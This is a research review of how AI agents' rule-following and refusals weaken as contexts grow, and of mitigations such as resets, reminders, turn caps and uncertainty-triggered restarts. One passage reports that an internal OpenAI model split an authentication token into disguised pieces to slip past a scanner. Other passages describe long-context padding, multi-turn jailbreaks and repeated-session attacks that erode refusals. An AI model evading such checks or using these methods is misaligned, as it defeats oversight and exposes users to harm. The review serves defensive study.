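If accuracy declines in equal steps from 98% on the first turn to 90% on the last, only about 4.5% of sessions have no errors. If a reset or a repeated rule restored accuracy to 98% every ten turns, that figure would rise to about 25%. Restoring it on every turn would raise the figure to at most 36%, because the model would still fail 2% of the time even with a fresh rule.

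Turns are not independent, because a reply that breaks a rule stays in the context and may make the next violation more likely. When that happens, violations cluster in some sessions, and more sessions have none than the formula predicts. The exponent is also wrong for many rules. For example, the ban on unchecked deletion matters only when the agent might delete something, which could happen five times in a week or 500.

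Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, give a version that doesn't assume the risky moments are independent. If the chance of a violation is at least ε at each of n risky moments, whatever happened earlier in the session, the chance of at least one violation is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1% and 50 risky moments, the chance is at least 39%. As n grows, it approaches certainty unless the risk at each moment shrinks quickly enough.

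### Prohibitions and requirements

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that prohibitions wear off faster than other rules, which would matter because safety rules are often prohibitions. In the experiment, a model helped to debug a web application. On the second turn it read a policy file with three requirements (a fixed opening, a fixed closing tag and an incident number in every response) and five prohibitions (no bullet points, headers, code blocks, first person or use of the word "however"). After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long incident summary, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules.

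Mistral Large 3 followed the rule against bullet points in 73% of summaries at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time, so an operator who checked only for that would have missed the decline. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%.

The evidence for a general law is much weaker than the title suggests. The study covered 12 models but recorded rule-by-rule results for only four. Gemma 4 31B followed every rule almost perfectly at every depth. Nemotron's compliance with the bullet-point rule varied without a clear trend. Qwen followed the four prohibitions other than the bullet-point ban at least 90% of the time, and among those four, Mistral's compliance fell steeply only for the ban on code blocks. Qwen often missed one requirement even without any added text, ending its summaries with the required tag only 23% to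 47% of the time. Most of the decline was therefore in compliance with the bullet-point ban, and models tend to use bullet points in the kind of summary the user requested.

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found nearly the opposite pattern. Mittal gave three models a formatting rule together with extra work, such as arithmetic problems or an article to summarize. The extra work barely affected compliance with bans on commas and particular words. Compliance fell most, by up to 50 percentage points, for requirements that applied at the end of the reply. Mittal's explanation is that a ban on commas applies at every word, whereas a required closing phrase applies only after hundreds of words about something else. Each type of rule had only six test items, so the individual figures are rough.

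Mittal added work to a single prompt, whereas Gamage lengthened a conversation. Despite this difference, their contrasting results suggest that the particular rule matters more than whether it says "always" or "never". *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) profiled 36 rules of eight kinds and also found that compliance fell faster for some than for others as more rules were combined. Models seem most likely to stop following a rule when it opposes what they would otherwise do. If so, a ban on deletion is at risk when the task is to tidy an inbox, though Gamage acknowledges that nobody had yet measured whether compliance with rules such as "never reveal API keys" declines as it does for the formatting rules.

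### Why a rule loses its effect

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them is uneven. The most popular is attention dilution. A language model produces each token by combining information from earlier tokens, with weights that add up to one. As the context grows, that total is spread over more tokens, so the weight on an earlier instruction may shrink.

Much of the literature assumes this mechanism instead of measuring it. *StateGate* (2026), for instance, assumes that the probability of an agent acting on a statement falls towards zero as the context grows, and derives its results from that assumption. Gamage names dilution as the cause but could not observe attention weights in commercial models. In the same study, adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools raised failure rates in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Neutral descriptions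 of similar length reproduced 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so the content of the added text mattered more than the amount.

The 2023 paper "Lost in the Middle" showed that models answered questions best when the relevant document came at the beginning or end of the input, and noticeably worse when it came in the middle. A 2025 report on "context rot" found that none of the 18 models tested, on inputs of up to 500,000 tokens, could retrieve information reliably across its whole context window. Newer models do better, but retrieval from long inputs is still unreliable. In Eliav's tests of factual recall, every model was close to perfect up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered between 67% and 87% of questions correctly, depending on how the text was formatted, and some of its errors were refusals to answer.

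Position seems to matter less, however, for obeying a standing rule than for finding a fact. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code with an instruction to begin every new or modified function with a short tag. Compliance did not detectably change when the instruction moved from the top of a 250-line file to the middle or bottom, or when the file grew from 25 lines to 500. Eliav found that moving rules between the system prompt and the user's message helped two models, hurt two others and made no clear difference to the fifth.

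McMillan did find a decline within sessions. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. If that rate were constant, an agent's compliance would drop from 90% to 79% after 15 more functions. The actual decline was uneven and depended on the task. In the median case, the first omission came at the fourth function. McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test it.

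That kind of decline fits a third explanation, in which later text competes with the rule. The agent's own code is part of that later text, and a function without the tag becomes an example for the next one. An experiment by Wang and Sun, which Kutomanov reviews, provides better-controlled evidence for competition. A model read a stream of updates to a set of values and had to give the latest value of each. With input length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% when it tracked two values to below 5% when it tracked 46. *StateWise* (2026) found a similar confusion with rules. After a user revoked a rule, Llama 3.1 8B still obeyed it on 11% of later turns.

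Competition is therefore the best supported of the three explanations, though most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks or small models. It also fits the experiment by Huang and colleagues described earlier, in which unrelated text of the same length did not cause the faults that the model's own replies did.

None of the explanations requires the model to lose access to the rule. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested whether it does by splitting conversations into two branches. The model had to carry out the next request in one branch and restate the rule it was supposed to be following in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model broke the rule even though it could state it correctly, which Zhu and Yuan call "state integrity collapse".

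The name is broader than the data support. Across seven models, average success was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. About 79 of 875 replies failed, and 47 of those came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best on Xu and colleagues' formatting rules. Excluding Gemini, the model still remembered the rule but didn't apply it in 84.4% of failures. An operator therefore can't check whether an agent will follow its rules by asking it what they are. A larger window or a better search through old messages would also prevent few of these failures, because the rule was already available.

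### Restating a rule instead of resetting

If an agent can remember a rule but not apply it, the harness can repeat the rule when it matters. Shen and colleagues tested this with a situation almost identical to the email agent's. A user asks an agent to clean an inbox and requires approval before any deletion. The agent complies, and after some unrelated, harmless exchanges, the user asks it to resume cleaning. The researchers built 103 scenarios like this and ran each with short and long histories, both with and without the rule repeated in the new request. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

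| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

GPT-5.5 violated the rule only when the history was long and the user had not repeated the rule. Repeating it in one sentence lowered the violation rate in a long history to that of a short one, and the agent kept everything it had learned in between. This is the most direct evidence available that restating a rule can replace a reset, at least when the problem is that the agent neglects a rule.

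By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, broke the rule in 17.5% of long-history runs even when the user had just repeated it, but in none of the short-history runs. A reset or a smaller context window might help such a model in a way that a reminder can't. Developers often use small models for routine work because they are cheap, so the case for short contexts may be strongest for that work. GPT-5.5 is older than the GPT-6 models, and the newest systems could have lower rates.

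Reminders also helped in other experiments, though the experiments vary in quality. In an earlier study that Kutomanov describes, a model received up to six formatting rules over 20 turns of questions about images. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Zhu and Yuan recovered up to 24.4 points by adding a structured statement of the rule. In Mittal's experiment, labelling the rule as important and adding a closing reminder brought compliance to between 90% and 100%. But the version with the reminder also left out the writing task that originally accompanied the rule, so part of the gain may have come from giving the model less to do. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every seven to ten turns for the weaker models, but none of the study's three conditions included reminders.

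*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent called OpenDev whose harness inserts short reminders just before the decisions where the agent tends to go wrong. Repeating the full system prompt every few turns would use tokens on instructions the agent doesn't need at that moment. In early trials, the agent followed the reminders noticeably better when they arrived as user messages than as system messages. The email agent's harness could repeat the manager's rule only when the agent is about to call the delete tool.

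The harness needs a reliable list of rules, and the agent may be a poor source for it. In *StateWise*, Llama 3.1 8B had to write out the rules in force before each answer. Its lists matched the real ones 0.3% of the time, and its compliance got worse. A larger model would probably do better. Shen and colleagues use a language model to record each rule when the user first gives it, along with the tasks and actions it applies to. Their system stores the rules outside the context and adds the relevant ones to later requests. It then checks each proposed action against them in code before the action takes effect. With both steps in place, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in five repetitions of the test. The check in code addresses the small rate at which the model breaks a rule it has just read, which neither a reminder nor a reset can fix.

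Moving a rule into the standing instructions, as Anthropic advises for Claude Code, protects it from a reset but leaves it at the start of the context, far from the agent's later decisions. A reset shortens that distance because the new context has little after the instructions. Dropping old turns, however, can make performance worse. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, tested a small Mistral model on conversations of more than 60 turns. It scored 6.32 out of 10 with the full history and 5.03 with only the last five turns. Their method, which keeps standing rules in a permanent prefix and retrieves older turns relevant to the question, scored 7.36. Without the prefix, its score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. Some of that fall is unsurprising, since a search by topic can easily miss the turn that contained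 the rule.

Restating a rule also adds text to the context without removing any, so the supplier's planted instruction and the messages about the disputed invoice remain. A developer who resets the context to remove them needs to restore the rules from the same stored list, because a summary may have left some out.

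## How context length affects refusals

A model's trained refusals survive a full reset, unlike a manager's rule, which a reset can erase. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud, and this training changes the weights. The refusals don't depend on any sentence in the context, so nobody has to restate them after a reset.

The rest of the context can still affect whether the model refuses. In the notation used earlier for belief shifts, the chance of refusing a harmful request x in context c is p(refusal | x, c). Training can bring this close to 1 in contexts like those the model was trained on, but it may be lower in very different ones. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) suggests that training concentrates on short sequences, so a long task is probably unlike what the model learned from. Safety tests have also been short. Even LongSafety,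 a benchmark for long inputs, used inputs of only about 5,000 tokens.

### Harmful tasks with padding

Hadeliya and colleagues tested refusals at much greater lengths using AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks with simulated tools and includes harmless tasks for comparison. The public test set has 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation, each in four versions. The researchers used the easiest version, which lists the steps and names the first tool to call, so that failures would reflect context length more than the difficulty of planning.

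They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of other text, called padding. In the main runs, the padding was random tokens placed after the task. They used a language model to judge whether the agent had refused, and a hand-written rubric to score how much of the task it had completed. The table shows how the results changed as the padding grew.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
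|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens of padding, the most tested |

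Grok has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. The abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but the results section says the rate was half the original 80%, which would be about 40%. The rate fell substantially in either case, but the figure is too uncertain to use in setting a context limit. A smaller problem is that DeepSeek's 10-point fall is reported for 200,000 tokens of padding, which would not fit in the model's context window, so the padding was presumably shorter.

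GPT-5's steady refusals are encouraging, but they don't show that it could still tell harmful tasks from harmless ones in a long context. The harmful tasks had up to 150,000 tokens of padding, while the harmless ones had at most 10,000 because of cost, so a model that refused everything at 150,000 tokens would have produced the same result.

Hadeliya and colleagues also judged GPT-5's replies with a stronger model and a stricter prompt than they used for the other models. OpenAI trains GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, an approach its paper *From hard refusals to safe-completions* calls "safe completions". GPT-5 therefore often offers a harmless alternative instead of a plain refusal, and the judge used for the other models missed these replies.

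### Why more refusals may not mean more safety

GPT-4.1-nano's apparent gain in safety seems to come at least as much from lost ability as from extra refusals. It refused far more harmful tasks and its score on them fell to about a third, but its score on harmless tasks also halved. If the padding halved its ability to do any task, and the share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, its harmful score would drop to about 32% of the original, close to what Hadeliya and colleagues measured. This calculation is rough, partly because an agent that refuses midway can still earn credit for completed steps.

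Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of those refusals, so they question the refusal rate as a measure of safety. An agent that loses track of its task among 200,000 random tokens might reply that it can't help, and a judge could count that as a refusal. GPT-4.1-nano also refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, while its ability to do the tasks kept falling.

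Grok refused less often as the context grew, but it did not complete more harmful tasks, because its scores on both harmful and harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek is a clearer example of length making an agent more dangerous. It could still do the tasks, and its score on harmful ones rose somewhat with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, possibly because it refused slightly less.

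A developer could get a better measure by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless tasks from the rate on harmful ones at the same context length. An agent that refused 40% of harmful tasks and 38% of similar harmless ones would barely be distinguishing between them. An agent that refused 30% and 1% would be distinguishing between them much better, despite refusing fewer harmful tasks.

### The type and position of the padding

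An agent's context rarely contains random tokens, so Hadeliya and colleagues also tried padding it with unrelated fiction, with factual text on a related subject, mostly from Wikipedia, and with a list of other tasks that the agent was told to ignore. GPT-4.1-nano did the largest amount of harmful work with fiction, followed by the factual text, random tokens and the list of tasks. Ordinary prose disrupted it less than random tokens did, so the main results may overstate how quickly an agent fails in normal use. But an inbox is full of requests meant for other people, so the email agent's context may resemble the list of tasks more than the fiction. The experiment included no code or tool logs, which fill much of a coding agent's context.

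GPT-4.1-nano and Grok deteriorated more slowly when the padding came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this is because the instructions were then closer to the point where the agent carried them out. If the email agent receives a harmful request on Friday, the week's mail comes before it, so the slower decline is more relevant. The main results are closer to an agent receiving the task on Monday and working on it as mail arrives. The comparison of positions used scores on harmful tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals.

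The effect also varied with the type of harm. GPT-4.1-nano began refusing more often at about 50,000 tokens for financial fraud and illegal activities, earlier than for some other categories. DeepSeek refused no disinformation or copyright tasks at any length. No category was the most affected in every model. These differences are tentative because the 44 tasks were split across eight categories, with only five or six in each.

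### Refusing after the work has begun

Hadeliya and colleagues distinguish immediate refusals from delayed ones, in which the agent makes at least one tool call before it refuses. A refusal rate counts both as equally safe, but the tool calls before a delayed refusal can do harm. Suppose an intruder takes over the manager's account and asks the email agent to collect the staff's bank details and send them to an outside address. If the agent refuses at once, nothing has changed. If it refuses only when it is about to send the email, it may already have gathered the details into one file, which the intruder can open.

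Only a small share of the refusals in the experiment were delayed, but that share grew as the context got longer, especially for Grok. Searching for information often looks innocent, which may be why an agent starts a task and then refuses to publish the result. Hadeliya and colleagues also suggest that long contexts make it harder for a model to recognize harm at the outset. They conclude that agents with long contexts may need safeguards that check their actions during a task.

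OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can stop it. Such a monitor needs a long record even when the agent has a short context, so a harness that resets the agent should keep the full log for the monitor.

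OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember instructions kept them aligned for longer. This finding concerns instructions more than refusals, but it supports the idea that the decline comes partly from a gap in training, which developers can narrow without shortening the context.

### OpenAI's reports on long conversations

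OpenAI had acknowledged a similar problem in ordinary chats a year earlier, in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. The statement is valuable because OpenAI can see far more long conversations than outside researchers can, but it doesn't include failure rates or the length at which the problem starts.

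Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models remained over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, selected because they were likely to cause failures. The updated GPT-5 scored 91% on a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The two sets differ, so these figures don't mean that the model was safer in long conversations than in short ones.

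Part of the improvement probably came from making the model safer in conversations of any length. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of safe replies to difficult requests for self-harm instructions rose from 80.5% for the August version to 89.0% for the October version, but it doesn't break these figures down by conversation length. The problem remained in 2026, when Moore and colleagues found that current models discouraged self-harm less often after 350 earlier messages.

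### Long conversations in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a test the company introduced that year to find problems that may appear only in long exchanges. A simulated user talks to the model about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm, and adapts to the model's replies. This avoids the weakness of the replayed transcripts described earlier.

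OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the percentage of replies that complied with its policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8 | 97.6 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100.0 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9 | 96.3 | 91.3 |

All the later models scored higher than GPT-5.1 Instant on mental health and self-harm, but GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.2 on self-harm. OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 largely comparable to GPT-5.3 and saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried GPT-5.5 with real users. But a newer model is not necessarily safer in these conversations, so a developer who changes models can't assume that the old length limit suits the new one.

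The scores also average over every reply in a conversation, so they can't show whether the model gets worse as the conversation grows. In a conversation with 20 replies, a score of 91.3% would mean between one and two violations on average, whether they came near the end or were spread evenly.

More recent reports are favourable but have a similar limitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects, and greater resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), "including across longer trajectories". In its multi-turn jailbreak test, attackers adapt to the model's answers, and the model succeeds only if it resists every attempt. OpenAI plots the results against the number of attempts, not the length of each conversation. It also scores agents on the safety of both their actions and their final replies,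 which can detect harm an agent does before it refuses. Astra did better than earlier models at avoiding harmful actions.

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model handled multi-turn safety tests about as well as Mythos 5 did. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat app improved how the model handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Refusals therefore depend on text in the context as well as on training.

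In an independent 2026 test, the AI research organization Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations between people in mental health crises and 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. The conversations contained over a million messages in total, or roughly 20 each, so the test provides little evidence about conversations with hundreds of messages, where OpenAI's warning matters most.

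### When a refusal depends on earlier messages

A short context can also make a model less likely to refuse, because a request may look harmless without the messages that came before it. If a user describes wanting to hurt a colleague and later asks when the colleague's office closes, only the earlier message reveals the danger. A delayed refusal is right in this case, since the model had no reason to refuse at the start.

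OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports on training models to make this connection. In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Starting a new chat would normally remove the warning signs, so OpenAI also has a model write "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when relevant to a serious risk. In tests across several conversations, the updates improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes can contain mistakes, and scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

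### Choosing a limit for a particular model

No single limit would have worked for the four models that Hadeliya and colleagues tested. Grok's refusals began falling well before 50,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's score on harmful tasks was still elevated at that length. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often in longer contexts, at least up to 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5's refusals didn't fall at any length tested. The experiment used padding rather than deliberate attacks, such as filling a context with examples of a model complying. It also tested older models. Current ones may keep refusing in longer contexts, but the published results don't establish a common threshold for them either.

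A developer therefore has to measure the effect for each model. To test the email agent, the developer would give it harmful requests and similar harmless ones after, say, 5,000, 50,000, 150,000 and 500,000 tokens of realistic mail, and record immediate refusals, delayed refusals and completed tasks separately. The developer would repeat the test whenever the model changed. The test would need more than 44 harmful tasks to detect small changes. If an agent refuses about half of 44 tasks, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so a ten-point difference between two lengths could easily be chance.

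The developer should also split some harmful requests across a reset, with the evidence of intent before the reset and the request after it. If the agent refuses the request in one continuous session but complies after the reset, a shorter context limit could make the agent less safe unless the harness carries that evidence forward.

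## Capping and restarting conversations

A developer can keep contexts short by ending each conversation after a fixed number of turns. On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited users of Bing Chat, the chatbot it had just added to its search engine, to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports that the chatbot had told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he wasn't happily married, and had insisted to another user that the year was still 2022.

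### The Bing Chat cap

Microsoft introduced the limit because very long chats can "confuse the underlying chat model", according to its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge*. Users who reached the limit had to clear the context and start a new topic. In an earlier post about the chatbot's first week, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that didn't suit its intended tone. Microsoft suspected that the model lost track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone.

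A cap of five turns was well below the length at which Microsoft had seen problems. It inconvenienced few people, since most users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Microsoft also presented the cap as a protection against harm. *The new Bing* (2023), which describes the company's approach to responsible AI, lists the turn limit among the safeguards under the heading "Limiting conversational drift".

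Five days after imposing the cap, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reports that it already planned to allow 100 per day. Microsoft also added a counter so that users could see when a reset was coming. The session limit then rose to 8 turns, and by 1 June the limits were 30 per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). After 15 weeks, the session limit was twice the length at which Microsoft first reported problems.

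Part of the explanation may be that Microsoft found a more direct fix. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* describes a tagging system, introduced in the same week as the eight-turn limit, that helped the model distinguish the user's messages, search results and its own replies. If the model's confusion came from mixing these up, labelling them would help without discarding anything. gHacks plausibly takes the higher limit as a sign that the tags worked. But Microsoft was changing the product daily and didn't report in its posts how often Bing misbehaved before and after each change, so the effect of the cap is unknown.

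Anthropic reported in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) that deliberate attacks using many examples also grow stronger as the context gets longer. The company said that limiting the context window would be the simplest way to stop these attacks entirely, but it preferred a solution that kept the benefits of long inputs.

### What a full reset guarantees

A full reset leaves the email agent with only its standing instructions s and task q, as long as the harness loads no stored notes. The chance that it gives response y is then

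p(y | s + q)

which is what it was before the first message arrived. If the agent had a 2% chance of approving a supplier's disputed invoice on Monday morning, it has a 2% chance again on Tuesday morning, however persuasive Monday's messages were. The guarantee covers the probabilities and not any single response, and it requires the same model with the same settings. It also restores the agent's original faults. An agent that was wrong about the invoice before anyone argued with it will be wrong again after the reset.

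A full reset would therefore undo the shifts that Geng and colleagues measured over successive rounds of persuasion. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared this kind of reset with weaker ones. Seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters answered 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two collections, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro. A simulated user then argued for a particular wrong answer with growing insistence. One question, for example, asked whether toads are frogs (they are), and the user maintained that they are different species. Afterwards, Shnaidman tried to restore the model's original behaviour in several ways and measured what remained of the pressure:

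gap = p(wrong answer after recovery) − p(wrong answer in a clean context)

Asking the model to ignore the pressure often left much of its effect in place. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-14B gave the wrong answer a probability of 8.4% in a clean context and 95.7% after the pressure. When the user told it to disregard their earlier preference and rely on factual knowledge, the probability fell only to 35.6%. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 9.1% to 91.5%, then fell to 75.0% after the same instruction.

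The next table shows how many of the 14 combinations of model and question set recovered fully. A full recovery had to meet five criteria, including an average gap of no more than 2.5 percentage points.

| What happened to the earlier conversation | Method | Recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | User asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| Kept | User admits to having been wrong | 2 |
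| Kept | System message warns about the pressure | 2 |
| Kept | Model checks its own answer | 3 |
| Rewritten | Neutral summary | 11 |
| Rewritten | Reconstruction of the facts of the task | 12 |
| Removed | Fresh context | 14 |
| Removed | Deletion of the turns containing the pressure | 14 |

The perfect scores at the bottom are nearly guaranteed, because deleting the pressure leaves the model with almost the same text as in the clean condition. The low scores at the top are more useful because they show that an instruction like "forget everything I said" does not reset the conversation, whether a user types it or a harness adds it.

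Removing part of the pressure didn't work well either. In five combinations with some of the largest gaps, the average gap was 46.2 points with the full conversation. It fell to 40.8 points when Shnaidman deleted the most insistent message, and to 27.8 when he also deleted the medium-strength one. It fell to 0.1 only when no pressure remained. A filter that deletes a supplier's most aggressive email but keeps the polite ones would leave much of the influence in place.

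Neutral conversations produced an average gap of −0.7 points, so the length of the conversation wasn't responsible. But the earlier turns included the model's own replies as well as the user's claims, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the model staying consistent with itself. The models were also small by current standards, and Shnaidman's exploratory tests with open-ended answers gave weaker and less consistent results.

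Adding a block of trusted evidence was the one effective method Shnaidman found that kept the whole conversation. Accuracy was 92.9% with the evidence, compared with 36.8% when the model was only asked to ignore the pressure. The 92.9% is an upper bound because the evidence came from the benchmark's own reference answers. For the email agent, a signed delivery note fetched from the firm's records might serve the same purpose, but most decisions don't come with such a document.

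### The other party still remembers

A reset clears the agent's memory but not the supplier's, so the supplier can try again the next morning with a better argument, and the agent will treat it as the first attempt.

If an attacker has a 2% chance of success in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 sessions is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Full resets make the assumption that sessions are independent more accurate, because nothing on the agent's side connects one session to the next. The 2% chance per session is more doubtful, because an attacker who learns from each failure should do better over time. The 87% may therefore be too low. To keep the total risk over 100 sessions below 5%, a developer would have to reduce the chance per session to about 0.05%.

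Bing's daily limit mattered for this reason, although the session limit got more attention. Fifty turns a day allowed ten full sessions of five turns. If each session had a 2% chance of a successful attack, an attacker would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once a day. Microsoft later raised the limits to 30 turns per session and 300 per day, which still allowed ten full sessions. A session limit restricts how much influence can build up in one context, while a daily limit restricts how many times an attacker can start over. An agent that is frequently reset needs both, or at least a count of attempts that is kept across resets.

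Even a strong defence can lose much of its advantage when an attacker can keep starting new conversations. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against an automated attacker that sent a single message per attempt, with no earlier conversation. Without the defence, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 67.5% of harmful requests within three attempts and 90.8% within ten. With it, the figures were 11.7% and 38.3%. The 38.3% is close to the 34% that the three-attempt result would imply if every request were equally difficult and every attempt independent.

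Whether a cap lowers the total risk depends on how the risk changes during a conversation. Suppose that an attacker has 50 turns a day and that every turn carries the same 1% risk. The chance of a success is then 39% whether the attacker uses one long session or ten short ones. A cap helps only if later turns are more dangerous than early ones. Suppose instead that the risk is 0.1% on each of the first five turns and 2% on every turn after that:

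| Cap | Sessions in 50 turns | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| 10 turns | 5 | 41% |
| 5 turns | 10 | 5% |

These risk figures are invented, but they show how much a cap's benefit depends on its length. A ten-turn cap leaves half the turns in the dangerous part of the conversation and removes only about a third of the total risk. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that, on average, about half the earlier turns in successful multi-turn attacks were unnecessary. This suggests that the dangerous part can start early, so a cap has to be short to help.

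### Resetting when the model becomes uncertain

A short cap interrupts every conversation, including the many that are going well. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) tries to restart only those that need it. It builds on Laban and Hayashi's finding that models do worse when a user supplies a task in pieces, and hypothesizes that a sudden rise in a model's uncertainty marks the point where it loses track of the task.

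ERGO measures uncertainty as entropy. When a model writes a token, it assigns a probability P(v) to every token v in its vocabulary. The entropy at position i is

H_i = −Σ P_i(v) log P_i(v)

This is zero if the model puts all the probability on one token, and about 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly between two. ERGO works as follows.

1. After each reply, the harness averages H_i over all the tokens in that reply.
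2. It subtracts the average for the previous reply. If the rise exceeds a threshold τ, it starts a reset.
3. The model receives all the user's messages so far, without its own replies, and rewrites them as a single clear request.
4. A fresh instance of the model, with no access to the old conversation, answers the rewritten request.
5. The conversation continues from the new request and the new answer, and the harness drops the old branch.

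In the snowball problem described earlier, the model might work out an answer from Jay's rate of 20 snowballs an hour and then become uncertain when the user adds that two melt every 15 minutes. The rewritten request would include both facts and the question of how long Jay needs to make 60. The fresh instance, without the earlier answer in its context, could then calculate that Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

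The threshold differs between models, from 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.3 for GPT-4o. Khalid and colleagues set it by running each model on about 80 pieces of maths problems and recording how much its entropy rose from turn to turn. A model that solved about 90% of such problems got a threshold at the 90th percentile of those rises, so that only its largest rises would trigger a reset. They used each model's threshold for every kind of task.

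They tested five models on writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, captioning tables and solving maths problems. The table gives the average scores for two of the models.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Task split across turns | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| Split, with earlier pieces repeated on every turn | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Split, with all pieces repeated at the end | 57.7 | 66.3 |
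| Split, with ERGO | 71.8 | 75.6 |

Taken at face value, the results show that ERGO recovered most of the performance the models lost when they received the task in pieces. It also did better than repeating the user's messages, a method that leaves the model's faulty replies in the context.

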